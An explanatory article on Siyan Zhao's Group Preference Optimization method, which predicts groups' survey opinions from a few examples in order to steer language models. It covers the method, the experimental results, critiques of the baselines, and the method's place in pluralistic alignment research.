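# Siyan Zhao and Group Preference Optimization

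## Who is Siyan Zhao, and how does Group Preference Optimization work?

Siyan Zhao is a machine-learning researcher who studies how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn, reason and adapt to particular people. Zhao is the first author of *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023), which introduced a method of the same name (GPO). GPO predicts what a group of people prefers from a few examples of its answers, and uses the predictions to steer a language model to that group. The paper appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

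Zhao's homepage lists a bachelor's degree in engineering science, specialising in machine intelligence, from the University of Toronto. Before the doctorate, Zhao worked on autonomous driving, both on the perception of three-dimensional scenes and on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good outcomes. For instance, *Object Insertion Based Data Augmentation for Semantic Segmentation* (Ren, Zhao and Liu, 2022) describes inserting extra objects into laser scans so that a network could learn to label the scans from less hand-annotated data. At the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), Zhao joined Aditya Grover's MINT group, whose topics include learning from limited supervision. Zhao received an Amazon fellowship in August 2024. As an intern at Amazon, Zhao led the work for *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether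 chatbots respect what users have told them. A part-time internship at Meta contributed to *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning. In February 2026 the homepage described Zhao as a fourth-year doctoral student.

### The problem in 2023

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a query and draws its reply from that distribution. By default, it uses the same distribution for everyone. This does no harm when a question has a right answer, but views on whether the United States should admit more legal immigrants, for example, differ by party, religion and age, so a single default will suit some people and misrepresent others.

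Zhao and colleagues took up the practical side of this. A developer may want a model to reflect the opinions of a great many groups, but have only a handful of answers from each. (A "group" here is any collection of people, or even a single individual. The word means something different in Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that appears in Zhao's later papers, where a group is a batch of answers that a model samples for the same problem.) Neither of the two families of methods available in 2023 handled that situation well.

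Prompting was the family of methods that required no training. The developer specifies the group in the model's input, for example by telling the model to answer as if it lived in the Northeast, or by pasting in several survey questions with the group's percentages and then asking a new one. The second variant relies on in-context learning, in which the model adapts to a task from examples in its input without changing its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. But a good prompt takes trial and error, may not carry over to another model, and holds only as many examples as the model's input window allows. More importantly, prompting did not work very well. Santurkar and colleagues and Durmus and colleagues, who compared language models with opinion surveys in 2023, had found that telling a model which group to represent did little or nothing to improve the match with that group's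 answers.

One family of methods relied on training, which took a lot of data and computation. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, here the answers of one group, which changes its weights. Alternatively, a developer first trains a reward model, which scores responses by how much people would prefer them, and then uses it to pick among responses or to train the language model by reinforcement learning. Such methods had made chatbots more helpful and less harmful, but they relied on large datasets that represented a single set of preferences. With only twenty answers from one country, a reward model may well fit the quirks of those answers and little else. Reinforcement learning with the usual algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), also keeps several large networks in memory at once and needs careful tuning. Newer methods such as Direct Preference Optimization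 don't need a reward model, but they still require a separate specialised model for every group.

When Zhao and colleagues predicted the opinions of about a thousand individuals, two of the methods required separate training for each person. They ran those two methods on only one of the fifteen surveys because they judged it impractical to run them on the rest.

### One module for many groups

Like prompting, GPO relies on a few examples, but the learning happens outside the language model. The base model, which the developer wants to steer, stays unchanged. Zhao and colleagues add a preference module, a small, separate transformer (the type of neural network that language models are built on). They train this module once, on many groups, to predict a group's other answers from a few known ones.

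GPO first turns answers into numbers. For a survey question with four answer options, it joins each option to the question, making four pieces of text. The base model converts every token (a word or a fragment of one) in a piece into a long list of numbers, and GPO averages these lists to get the piece's embedding, $x$. Zhao's team also tried using only the last token's list, which in models of this kind is the only one that the entire text can influence, but the average predicted opinions better. Each embedding then gets a score $y$, the share of the group that chose that option, so the four scores add up to one.

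Embeddings shorten the module's input. A hundred examples of, say, fifty tokens each would fill 5,000 positions as tokens but only a hundred as embeddings. Embeddings also reduce computation. The base model never changes and only the scores differ between groups, since every group answers the same survey questions, so the developer can compute each embedding once and store it.

Training then repeats a short cycle:

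1. Pick one of the training groups at random.
2. Pick a number $m$ at random, and split that group's $n$ pairs of embedding and score at random into $m$ context examples and $n-m$ targets.
3. Give the module the context examples in full, and the targets with a zero where the score should be.
4. Let the module predict the missing scores, and compare them with the real ones.
5. Adjust the module's weights slightly, and start again with another group.

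In principle, $m$ can be anything from 1 to $n-1$, but Zhao and coauthors drew it from between 10 and 100 in their experiments. Because $m$ varies, the module is trained with both little and ample evidence. All the options of a question go to the same side of the split. Otherwise, the module could find three of a question's four shares in the context and get the fourth by subtraction.

This procedure is a form of meta-learning, which means training on many small tasks so that a new one takes only a few examples. Each group is a task. Ordinary training on one group's answers would produce a module that predicts that group's opinions. Here the module is trained on the same embeddings repeatedly, with scores from different groups. Its input doesn't name the group, so the context examples are the only evidence of whose opinions it should predict. To do well on all the groups, it has to learn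 how answers are related, such as what a group's views on gun laws imply about its views on taxes.

A GPO module that ignored the context and predicted the average answer of the training groups would often be roughly right about a new group, since groups within one country agree on many things. Any test of GPO therefore has to distinguish adapting to a group from predicting the average.

For a group not included in training, the developer embeds the group's few known answers and gives them to the module as context, with the questions of interest as targets. The module then predicts the group's answers to those questions. The survey experiments used 15 context examples with one base model and 20 with the other. No weights change at this stage, in the module or in the base model. This is again in-context learning, but the module was trained specifically for it, whereas a prompted language model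 may have seen few examples of the prompt's format before.

### The objective

The paper states what training aims at in one line, which in slightly simplified notation is:

$$L(\theta) = \underset{g,\,m}{\text{average}}\;\sum_{i \in T} \log p_\theta\left(y_i \mid X,\, Y_C\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the module's weights, $g$ is a training group, and $m$ is the number of context examples. $T$ is the set of targets, $X$ is the embeddings of all $n$ examples, and $Y_C$ is the scores of the context examples only. The term after the logarithm is the probability the module assigns to the real score of target $i$, given $X$ and $Y_C$. The sum is over the targets, and the average is over random choices of group and context size. The goal of training is for the module to assign as high a probability as it can to the answers people really gave, across many groups and context sizes.

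Zhao and colleagues assume that the target scores are independent of one another given the context, so their joint probability is the product of their individual probabilities, and its logarithm is the sum above. This is a simplification, because a group's answers to related questions are correlated. They also tried versions that model these dependencies, but found no noticeable gain and kept the simpler form.

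The paper's pseudocode has a small slip in presentation, an instruction to "minimize" $L(\theta)$. This is a log-likelihood, which goes up as predictions improve, so training should maximise it. Following the pseudocode literally would train the module to make its predictions worse. The authors presumably meant to minimise the negative log-likelihood, which is common practice and equivalent to maximising $L(\theta)$.

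### Why the module is not an ordinary transformer

A transformer works by attention, which lets each token in the input draw information from other tokens. The transformers in chatbots add two features that suit sentences. Positional encodings mark each token's place in the sequence, and a mask lets each token draw only on the tokens before it. Survey answers have no inherent order, so both features would make the prediction depend on the order in which the examples happened to be listed. Group Preference Optimization omits both, following a design that Tung Nguyen and Grover published in 2022.

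The order of the context examples doesn't affect the predictions, because the model uses no positional encodings and every context example can attend to every other. The paper's term for this is context invariance.

Without positions, however, nothing would indicate which score belonged to which embedding if the two entered the module as separate tokens. Group Preference Optimization therefore joins each embedding and its score into a single token, so the pairing does not depend on position.

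A separate mask lets each target attend to the context examples but to no other target, which builds the independence assumption into the network. The formula lists all $n$ embeddings as given, but under the mask each prediction depends only on the context and the target's own embedding. Reordering the targets therefore reorders their predictions without changing them, a property called target equivariance in the paper. A pollster could also add ten questions without changing the predictions for the rest. The module can produce all its predictions in one pass, whereas a chatbot-style transformer would make them one at a time and feed each into the next.

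These guarantees make predictions consistent but not necessarily accurate, and would hold even for a module with random weights. They spare the module from having to learn from limited data that order is irrelevant. An ordinary transformer does have to learn this, and it predicted less well in the paper's comparison.

The module is tiny compared with the base models, which have 7 and 13 billion parameters. It has six layers, each with four attention heads (attention operations that run in parallel), and an internal feedforward width of 128. It starts with no training on language, so it relies on the base model's embeddings for the meaning of a question. Zhao and co-authors suggest that a module built on a pretrained language model might generalise better to unfamiliar material.

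### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to know how a group would answer the question "How much do you worry about climate change?", with the options "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not much" and "not at all". The numbers in this example are invented. The base model embeds the question four times, once with each option. The module takes the group's known answers as context and the four embeddings as targets, and returns a raw score for each option, here 1.39, 1.10, 0.69 and 0.

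A softmax converts the raw scores into percentages by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

| Option | Raw score | *e* to that power | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 1.39 | about 4 | about 40% |
| A fair amount | 1.10 | about 3 | about 30% |
| Not much | 0.69 | about 2 | about 20% |
| Not at all | 0 | 1 | about 10% |

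Only the differences between raw scores affect the shares, so adding 5 to all four scores would leave the shares unchanged. The softmax also makes the shares add up to one. The mask doesn't ensure this, because the module computes the score of "not much" without reference to the scores of the other three options.

The repair is a little crude. If a survey drops "a fair amount" and the remaining embeddings stay the same, the other three options absorb its 30% in proportion to their size, giving about 57%, 29% and 14%. Real respondents who worry a fair amount would mostly move to a neighbouring answer, and few would choose "not at all". This hardly matters when a survey's options are fixed, but it can matter when using the scores to compare changing sets of responses.

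### From scores to text

In the survey experiments, the final output is the predicted shares. The base model supplies embeddings but generates no text. A developer who wants to steer what a chatbot writes needs a further step, and Zhao and colleagues sketch a few options.

The simplest method is best-of-*n* selection. The base model drafts, say, eight replies to a user's request. The module takes a few of the group's earlier ratings as context (for instance, on a scale from 1 to 7) and predicts how the group would rate each draft. The user gets the draft with the highest predicted rating. The same module can serve any number of groups, since only the context changes. One drawback is that the base model must write eight drafts for every reply. Another is that if the base model's tendencies keep a group's point of view out of all eight drafts, the selected reply will lack it too.

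People often find it easier to say which of two replies they prefer than to score either one. For such feedback, each context example contains two responses, and the module learns to predict which one is preferred. In use, it compares every pair of drafts (28 comparisons for eight drafts) and picks the draft with the highest win rate.

The last option is to use the module as a reward model and train the base model against its scores with PPO. The developer then no longer has to run the module alongside the base model. But this changes the base model's weights for one group at a time, which brings back much of the per-group training that GPO was designed to avoid. The remaining advantage is that the reward model for a new group would need a few answers instead of thousands.

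The paper describes these uses but doesn't test them, since all its experiments use multiple-choice questions. Free text would also require a different kind of evidence. Pollsters already publish how Hindus, Republicans or Nigerians answered a given question, but ratings of long chatbot replies by group would largely have to come from new surveys. The paper leaves for later work what form a group's feedback should take and how to measure whether a long reply suits the group.

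## How well did the method predict the opinions of groups and individuals?

Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on opinion surveys, where anyone can check a prediction against real percentages.

For groups within the United States, Zhao's team used OpinionQA, which Santurkar and colleagues built from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The test covers 22 groups, such as Southerners, Republicans, Hindus and people with low incomes, and 500 questions on which such groups often disagree. For countries, the team used GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus and colleagues built from two series of international surveys. To save computation, the team kept 14 of its 138 countries, including Nigeria, China, Germany and Brazil, with 2,554 questions.

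One base model was Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA trained further on 52,000 examples of following instructions. The other was Llama2-13B-chat, whose training included more than a million human preferences about helpfulness and safety. Both date from 2023 and are far weaker than 2026 models.

In each experiment, the module trained on 40, 60 or 80% of the groups and then predicted the answers of the rest. With 80% in training, only four or five of the American groups and about three of the countries were left for testing. The authors ran each experiment with three random seeds and averaged the results.

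### The alignment score

The alignment score runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the predicted shares match the real ones exactly. Most answers in OpinionQA have an order, for example from "a great deal" to "not at all", and a prediction loses more the further it puts answers from their proper place. For one question with $N$ options, leaving out refusals, the score is

$$A = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total movement between answer options that turns the predicted shares into the real ones. Each share that moves is multiplied by the number of steps it moves, and the results are added up. The longest possible move is $N-1$ steps, so a prediction that puts everyone at the wrong end of the scale scores 0. The final score is the average over all questions.

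Suppose a group's real answers to a question with four options are 50, 30, 10 and 10%, and the prediction is 40, 30, 20 and 10%. To match the real answers, a tenth of the predicted answers must move two steps, from the third option to the first, so $W$ is 0.2 and the score is 1 − 0.2/3, or about 0.93. For a uniform guess of 25% for each option, $W$ is 0.7 and the score is about 0.77.

A guess that uses no information about the group or the question thus scores more than three quarters of the maximum, so a score above 0.9 is less impressive than it sounds, and differences of a few hundredths matter.

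The options in GlobalOpinionQA mostly have no order, so Zhao and colleagues replaced $W/(N-1)$ with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares two distributions option by option without regard to their order. By that measure, the same prediction would score about 0.89 (with natural logarithms) instead of 0.93. Lower scores for countries than for American groups therefore don't prove that countries are harder to predict.

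### The comparison with seven other methods

| Method | How it predicts a group's answers | Survey answers it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform distribution | Gives every option the same share | None |
| Base model | Takes the language model's own probabilities for the options | None |
| Steered model | Does the same after a prompt that names the group | None |
| Few-shot prompt | Does the same after a prompt with some of the group's answers | A few from the test group |
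| Fine-tuning per group | Trains the language model on the group's answers | A few from the test group |
| Reward model per group | Trains a model to score the options for that group | A few from the test group |
| In-context fine-tuning | Trains the language model on many groups to use examples in its prompt | Those of the training groups, then a few from the test group |

"A few" means 15 answers with Alpaca and 20 with Llama2, the same numbers that GPO received as context.

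GPO scored highest on both datasets. Averaged over the two base models and the three ways of dividing the groups, it scored 7.1% higher than in-context fine-tuning on OpinionQA and 8.4% higher than the next-best method on GlobalOpinionQA. With Alpaca on OpinionQA, it scored between 0.92 and 0.95. A 7% gain at that level is about 0.06, which roughly halves the distance to a perfect score. GPO also trained faster than in-context fine-tuning, which took about 4.7 times as long on the same type of graphics card.

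Some of the other methods did badly. Without steering, Alpaca matched the American groups about as well as a uniform guess, and Llama2-13B-chat did worse than that. Zhao and colleagues suspect that safety training pushes Llama2 towards whichever option seems least harmful. Adding a group's own answers to the prompt lowered the scores further, perhaps because the format was rare in the models' training data. Fine-tuning for each group helped. The separate reward models did worse than fine-tuning, which the researchers attribute to overfitting on so few answers.

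Of the seven methods compared with GPO, only in-context fine-tuning also learned from other groups' answers. GPO's lead over the other six therefore comes partly from extra information, not just from better use of the 15 or 20 examples.

The GPO paper does not estimate how much error is unavoidable, so it is unknown how close these scores come to the best attainable ones. A survey reaches only some members of a group, so even a second survey of the same group would not reproduce the first exactly. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (2025), which tested a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on OpinionQA groups absent from its training, estimated this error by repeatedly resampling the respondents.

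The authors varied the number of examples for one country, Nigeria, to see how many each method needs, using Llama2 as the base model. GPO's score rose with fewer than ten examples. Few-shot prompting also improved, but it levelled off and varied more between runs, while fine-tuning and the reward model improved slowly. Although Nigeria is only one of the 14 countries, the curve is important evidence that GPO uses the examples it is given, because a module that always predicted the same average would not improve with more of them.

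### Changes to the design

The authors also changed parts of the design to see which ones mattered. All the scores in this table come from Alpaca embeddings.

| Share of groups in training | GPO, OpinionQA | GPO with a description of the group, OpinionQA | GPO, GlobalOpinionQA | Standard transformer, GlobalOpinionQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.920 | 0.900 | 0.798 | 0.780 |
| 60% | 0.926 | 0.916 | 0.820 | 0.782 |
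| 80% | 0.946 | 0.926 | 0.799 | 0.772 |

A standard transformer scored 0.02 to 0.04 lower than GPO. The paper's caption for this comparison lists both datasets, but the scores fit only GlobalOpinionQA, since GPO scored at least 0.92 on OpinionQA with the same base model and the same shares of training groups.

More surprisingly, adding a description of the group to the module's input lowered the score from 0.946 to 0.926 with 80% of groups in training. With 60%, the drop was smaller than the variation between runs. Zhao and colleagues reason that the small module, unlike a language model, has no general knowledge about such groups. The small number of groups must also contribute, since the module had at most 18 descriptions from which to learn what a description implies about opinions.

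The choice of embedding made a larger difference. Using only the last token's embedding gave 0.903, while averaging the embeddings of all tokens gave 0.946. Joining the two gave 0.942, about the same as the average alone.

### Individuals

People in the same demographic group disagree with one another, so the authors also tried to predict individuals' opinions. They took 100 people and 30 questions from each of OpinionQA's 15 surveys, which cover different topics. They used 12 of each person's answers as context to predict the other 18. For GPO and in-context fine-tuning, they trained on 40% of the people and tested on the remaining 60%.

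An individual picks one option, so there are no shares of answers to compare. Zhao and colleagues instead took the option with the highest predicted score and counted how often it matched the person's answer. Across the 15 topics, GPO did better by this measure than the other methods, including prompts that listed a person's income, religion, age and other traits. They ran the full set of methods only on the survey about guns.

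The paper's charts mark the accuracy of random guessing, which is easy to beat. A comparison with always predicting the most common answer would also have been informative. If 70% of people choose the same answer, that prediction is right 70% of the time without any knowledge of the person. Stronger baselines can be hard to beat. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark of language models that imitate survey respondents, found that the models reproduced a group's spread of answers fairly well, but at best matched the benchmark's baseline on individual answers and usually did worse. Those models were prompted, and a trained module like GPO's may do better.

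### Did training include the test questions?

The paper describes training the module on all of each training group's answers to the shared questions, and it mentions no questions held out for testing. So when the module predicts what Hindus think about climate change, it has very probably been trained on nine to eighteen other groups' answers to the same question, though not on the Hindus' answers.

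The 22 groups in OpinionQA share members. A Protestant woman from the South, for example, belongs to three of them. If "women" is a test group, many of its members have already contributed to the training data as Southerners, Protestants or Democrats. Countries do not overlap in this way, so GlobalOpinionQA is the cleaner test of adapting to a new group.

In effect, the experiments fill in a table whose rows are groups and whose columns are questions. Every column already has entries from other groups, and the module completes a new row from 15 or 20 known cells. A pollster could use this to ask a new group a short list of questions and estimate its answers to hundreds more that other groups had already answered.

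Chatbot users often ask questions that no survey has covered. To steer a chatbot toward a group's views on such a question, the module would have to infer the group's opinion from its known views on other subjects, without any other group's answer to learn from. GPO can take an unfamiliar question as input, but these experiments don't establish how well it would predict the answers.

### The missing average

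None of the seven baselines simply predicts the average answer of the training groups. The instructions that Zhao and colleagues published with their code cover several baselines, but not one of this kind. Such a baseline would have been easy to add, since it requires no neural network and no answers from the test group.

The training groups' average could also be a hard baseline to beat. If that average were 45, 30, 15 and 10% in the worked example, it would score 0.97, higher than the prediction's 0.93. The uniform guess can't replace this baseline, because it ignores what people in general think about the question.

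*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) included a comparable baseline, which assigned every group its country's national figures. On 278 questions held out from training, this put an average of 5.6% of answers under the wrong option. Imam's fine-tuned language model, which adjusts the national figures for each group, reduced this to 4.5%. Imam's company sells the model and so had an incentive to find a large improvement, yet the national figures alone came close to matching it. An average would probably do worse on OpinionQA, whose 500 questions divide the groups.

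The paper argues that GPO adapts to particular groups. Its main example is a question about climate change, with pie charts for six groups. GPO raised the share of the first option for Hindus, as it should have, and kept the answers of college graduates evenly spread. These and the other charts in the paper are examples, so they don't measure how often such adjustments are right.

The Nigerian results are better evidence of adaptation, since the predictions improved as the module received more Nigerian answers. In-context fine-tuning had access to the same training groups' answers and still scored lower, so that access alone does not produce GPO's scores. But in-context fine-tuning may have learned the averages less accurately. GPO therefore probably adapts to some extent, but the paper does not establish how much of a score like 0.946 is due to adaptation. One direct test would be to give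 the module another group's answers as context and see how far the score falls.

### Predictions and replies

All these scores measure the accuracy of the module's predicted shares. On their project page, Zhao and colleagues refer to "GPO-aligned LLM outputs", which is misleading because the base model remains unchanged. With prompting and per-group fine-tuning, by contrast, the score reflects how the language model itself would answer. The comparison is therefore between a module that predicts opinions and language models that have to express them, so more accurate predictions do not necessarily lead to better replies.

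Zhao and coauthors acknowledge several limits besides the multiple-choice format. Surveys may not represent a whole group. All the data were in English, which may distort the results for people who would normally answer in another language. The researchers also warn that fitting a model to a group's preferences could make the model less helpful or more harmful, and none of the experiments measured these effects.

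No one appears to have tested GPO's survey predictions with a current model. *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Tianyu Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) retrained the module on the original groups, but still used Alpaca-7B. Other researchers have tested how well GPO predicts which of two chatbot replies an individual will choose, where guessing is right half the time. GPO was right 54 to 58% of the time with Llama 3 models in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025), and 57 to 59% with Llama 3.1 in *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

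## What does the method contribute to pluralistic alignment?

Pluralistic alignment aims to make AI systems serve people whose values differ. It treats disagreement among them as information, whereas developers usually train a chatbot on many people's pooled preferences, which treats disagreement as noise around an average. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can serve such people, and cites GPO as work on one of them.

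### Three kinds of pluralism

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the country should admit more immigrants.

An Overton-pluralistic model would present all the reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the Overton window, the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if it has suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Somebody has to decide which answers qualify, and a bad decision can give a fringe view as much space as a well-supported one.

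A steerable model would answer a query $x$ from a perspective consistent with a chosen attribute $a$, such as a culture, a political philosophy or a single value. This suits a speechwriter who wants a draft in line with a party's views. Somebody has to decide which attributes to allow, and a broad attribute can reduce a varied population to a stereotype.

A distributionally pluralistic model would give each answer as often as some reference population does. If 60% of that population want fewer immigrants, the model would give that answer in 60% of its replies over many runs. A pollster could try out a questionnaire on such a model. A general chatbot, however, has no obvious reference population, and it would express harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

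### Where GPO fits

Sorensen's team lists GPO under steerable pluralism. So does *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), although it describes GPO's two survey datasets as tests of distributional alignment. Both labels fit to a degree, because the context examples determine whose opinions the module predicts and the prediction is a distribution.

But the module can predict the distribution of a group's preferences accurately without making the chatbot distributionally pluralistic. If it predicts that 60% of the group favour one answer and 40% another, best-of-*n* selection would return the majority's answer every time. To preserve the split, a developer would have to draw answers at random in proportion to the predicted shares.

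GPO is not a method for Overton pluralism. The module could estimate how much support an answer has in each group, but popularity is only part of what makes an answer reasonable, and a language model would still have to write an overview of the reasonable answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives.

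GPO also leaves open what to do when groups conflict. There is no conflict if each user can get a different reply, but a city's information service may have to give everyone the same one. Suppose three groups would rate two possible replies as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.3 |
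| Reply 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.6 |

Reply 1 has the higher average rating, and reply 2 is the better choice if the worst-served group takes priority. GPO can predict the six ratings, but it has no rule for choosing between the replies. A similar problem arises when one person belongs to several groups. For a Republican Hindu from the South, the module may predict three different answers, one for each group. A developer could treat that combination as its own group.

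### Disagreement within a group

One objection to aligning models with groups is that members of a group disagree. *No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai et al., 2024) shows how this can distort training. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. If some people prefer A to B and others prefer B to A, these pairs partly cancel out, and the remaining training signal favours the majority. In the paper's training runs, DPO made the models better at favouring the majority's preferred responses and steadily worse at favouring the minority's.

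GPO should preserve minority views because its module predicts the share of a group that prefers each answer, so a minority of 30% should appear as 30%. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that GPO's experiments cover only multiple-choice questions. Their own method, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), extends to text. The model first generates a belief, such as "very bad job", and then a response that expresses it. Training matches the probabilities of the beliefs to the group's real shares and teaches the model to prefer responses that fit the belief it has generated. Opposing preferences no longer cancel out, because they belong to different beliefs.

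To test this, the team had GPT-3.5 turn questions and answers from GlobalOpinionQA into short dialogues. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon distance between the beliefs of one model, Pythia-2.8B, and each country's real answers, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Training method | United States | Pakistan | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.352 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
| In-context fine-tuning | 0.134 | 0.140 | 0.211 |
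| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.137 |
| GDPO | 0.068 | 0.083 | 0.087 |

In-context fine-tuning came second to GPO on OpinionQA. Yao's team did not run GPO, so the table doesn't show whether GPO or their method is more accurate.

The GDPO-trained model's responses were less impressive than its beliefs. GPT-4o judged that only 57 to 59% of the responses expressed the belief the model had just generated, so turning a predicted opinion into text seems hard, at least for a small model. GDPO also needs a separate model for each group, which GPO was meant to avoid.

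Even if the module predicted perfectly what share of Nigerians holds each opinion, a developer who knows only that a user is Nigerian couldn't tell which opinions that user holds. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem when they treat one person as a group, but the module then needs answers from that person, not just their nationality or religion.

### Harmful views and persuasion

In their ethics statement, Zhao's team concede that GPO can fit a model to a group's preferences "even if those preferences are harmful", and that the model may reproduce prejudice in the survey data. They also warn that someone could use tailored responses to persuade members of a group to act unethically, or to show them how. They offer no safeguard and leave the problem to future work.

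The severity of the danger depends on how a developer uses the predictions. Best-of-*n* selection only chooses among the base model's responses, so it can't return anything the base model refuses to write. Reinforcement learning against the module's scores lacks this protection because it changes the base model.

A campaign may be able to persuade people without generating any forbidden text. It could write eight versions of a misleading message and use the GPO module to pick one for each of 22 groups. The module needs only a few answers from each group, so this would also be cheap. It might not work, since people can approve of a message without changing their minds.

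Sorensen and colleagues would let developers steer models only within an acceptable range of attributes. Ryan and colleagues, whose SynthesizeMe method personalises reward models, recommend a separate system that checks responses against strict ethical rules. Such measures could catch open hatred but would do less about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear. Ryan's team expect personalisation to make sycophancy worse.

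The *Roadmap* separates questions that have a correct answer from those with several reasonable ones, but GPO has no step that does this. If most of a group believes something false about vaccines, a module that accurately predicts the group's preferences will give the false answer the highest score. A developer would have to decide beforehand which questions to exclude from steering.

### Opinions and chat preferences

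A survey shows what people think, which may differ from what they want an assistant to write. A supporter of gun control, for example, might ask a chatbot for the best case against it. People's comparisons of replies, which GPO can also use, would be better evidence of what they want.

Ryan and colleagues tested GPO on such evidence, using comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users judge replies from two anonymous models, and from PRISM, an international dataset that focuses on values and controversial topics. They kept only users with at least five comparisons, requests that left room for personal taste, and pairs of replies on which five automated judges disagreed. This left 131 users from Chatbot Arena and about 720 from PRISM.

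The table shows how often each method picked the reply that the user preferred. The ranges cover three sizes of Llama 3 model.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Prompt with the user's demographic details | not tested | 54–55% |
| GPO | 54–58% | 55–56% |
| SynthesizeMe prompt (best version for each model) | 55–62% | 52–58% |
| Reward model without personalisation | 68–71% | 62–64% |

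A SynthesizeMe prompt contains a description of the user that a language model writes from their past choices, often with examples of those choices. GPO did slightly better than using demographic details, which suggests that a person's past choices are more informative than age or nationality. But it did much worse than a reward model given no information about the individual user.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPO. The general reward model learned from the much larger unfiltered datasets, whereas the Chatbot Arena benchmark had only 23 training users, which is very few for a method that learns by comparing many groups. The filtering also removed the easy cases. Even so, a developer with plenty of general data would do better to start with an ordinary reward model, as Ryan's team advise, and then add personalisation.

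Chat preferences also depend on both opinion and style. Someone may choose a reply because it is shorter or friendlier, and a single comparison doesn't show why they chose it. We could probably learn little about such tastes from people's answers about immigration or taxes.

Much of the later research treats GPO as a way to model individual users. It is a comparison method in *One Adapts to Any* (2026), *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) and *PerSPL* (October 2026). *PerSPL* contrasts GPO, which takes a user's earlier choices as input, with methods that fit a few parameters to each user.

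### Adjusting the language model itself

GPO uses an unchanged base model to generate text. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the language model instead. Its method uses neural processes, a family of meta-learning networks that also includes GPO's module.

One network condenses a user's choices between pairs of replies into a short list of numbers. From such a list, the system computes multipliers for the language model's parameters:

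$$\theta' = \theta \odot \tau$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\tau$ is this user's multipliers, and $\odot$ multiplies each parameter by its own multiplier. Another user's choices produce different multipliers, so one trained model can serve many people. The adjusted model doesn't have to write eight drafts to find a suitable one, and it might express views that the unadjusted model rarely would. But the developer has to train the language model, whereas GPO only needs its embeddings.

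Kobalczyk and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users, half of whom always chose the more helpful reply and half the more honest one. They used only pairs of replies in which the two criteria conflicted. A reward model that ignored the user was right half the time. One that took ten of the user's choices into account was almost as accurate as models trained separately for each type of user. A version of the language model Gemma-2B, adjusted as described above, also learned to favour the replies each user preferred. However, two such distinct types of user are much easier to tell apart than real people are.

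The team also worked out how much a single choice reveals. If helpfulness and honesty scores are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, the best possible guess about the user's type is wrong with probability

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}$$

When the two criteria always conflict ($\rho = -1$), one choice shows which criterion is being used, and the error is zero. With no correlation, the error is 25%. When the criteria always agree ($\rho = 1$), it is 50%, the same as guessing at random. The same reasoning applies to GPO's context examples. The module would learn almost nothing about a new group from fifteen answers to questions on which all groups agree, so a pollster should ask questions on which groups disagree.

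### Training without pooling the answers

Training GPO requires one developer to hold every group's answers. PluralLLM, by Srewa and colleagues, removes this requirement through federated learning, in which participants train a shared model without handing over their data. Each group trains a copy of the module on its own answers and sends the resulting weights to a server. The server averages the weights, giving more influence to groups with larger datasets, and returns the result for another round.

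The researchers compared PluralLLM with ordinary GPO training on the international survey, using 60% of the groups for training. PluralLLM's alignment score on the remaining groups was about 4% higher, and both methods' scores were about equally even across groups. PluralLLM also converged after 634 rounds instead of 1,180, which the team describe as 46% faster.

That figure measures rounds of communication, not computation. Each group makes six passes over its data in a PluralLLM round, compared with one in an epoch of ordinary training. PluralLLM therefore needed about 3,800 passes per group to converge, while ordinary training needed 1,180. The extra training may also explain some of the gain in accuracy, since PluralLLM ran for 1,300 rounds and ordinary training for 1,300 epochs.

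Groups gain some privacy by keeping their answers, but Srewa's team note that an attacker may be able to infer sensitive information from shared weights. The experiment shows that the procedure works, but because it used national percentages from published surveys, it didn't test how well the procedure protects privacy.

### One model for groups that disagree

*APPA* (Srewa, Tianyu Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) addresses groups with conflicting preferences. It uses PluralLLM's predictions to train a language model by reinforcement learning. The model reads a survey question and either estimates the share that each answer would get or ranks the answers. Its prompt doesn't name a group, so a single response has to serve all of them. Each group's reward depends on how close the response comes to PluralLLM's prediction for that group, and the server combines the rewards into one.

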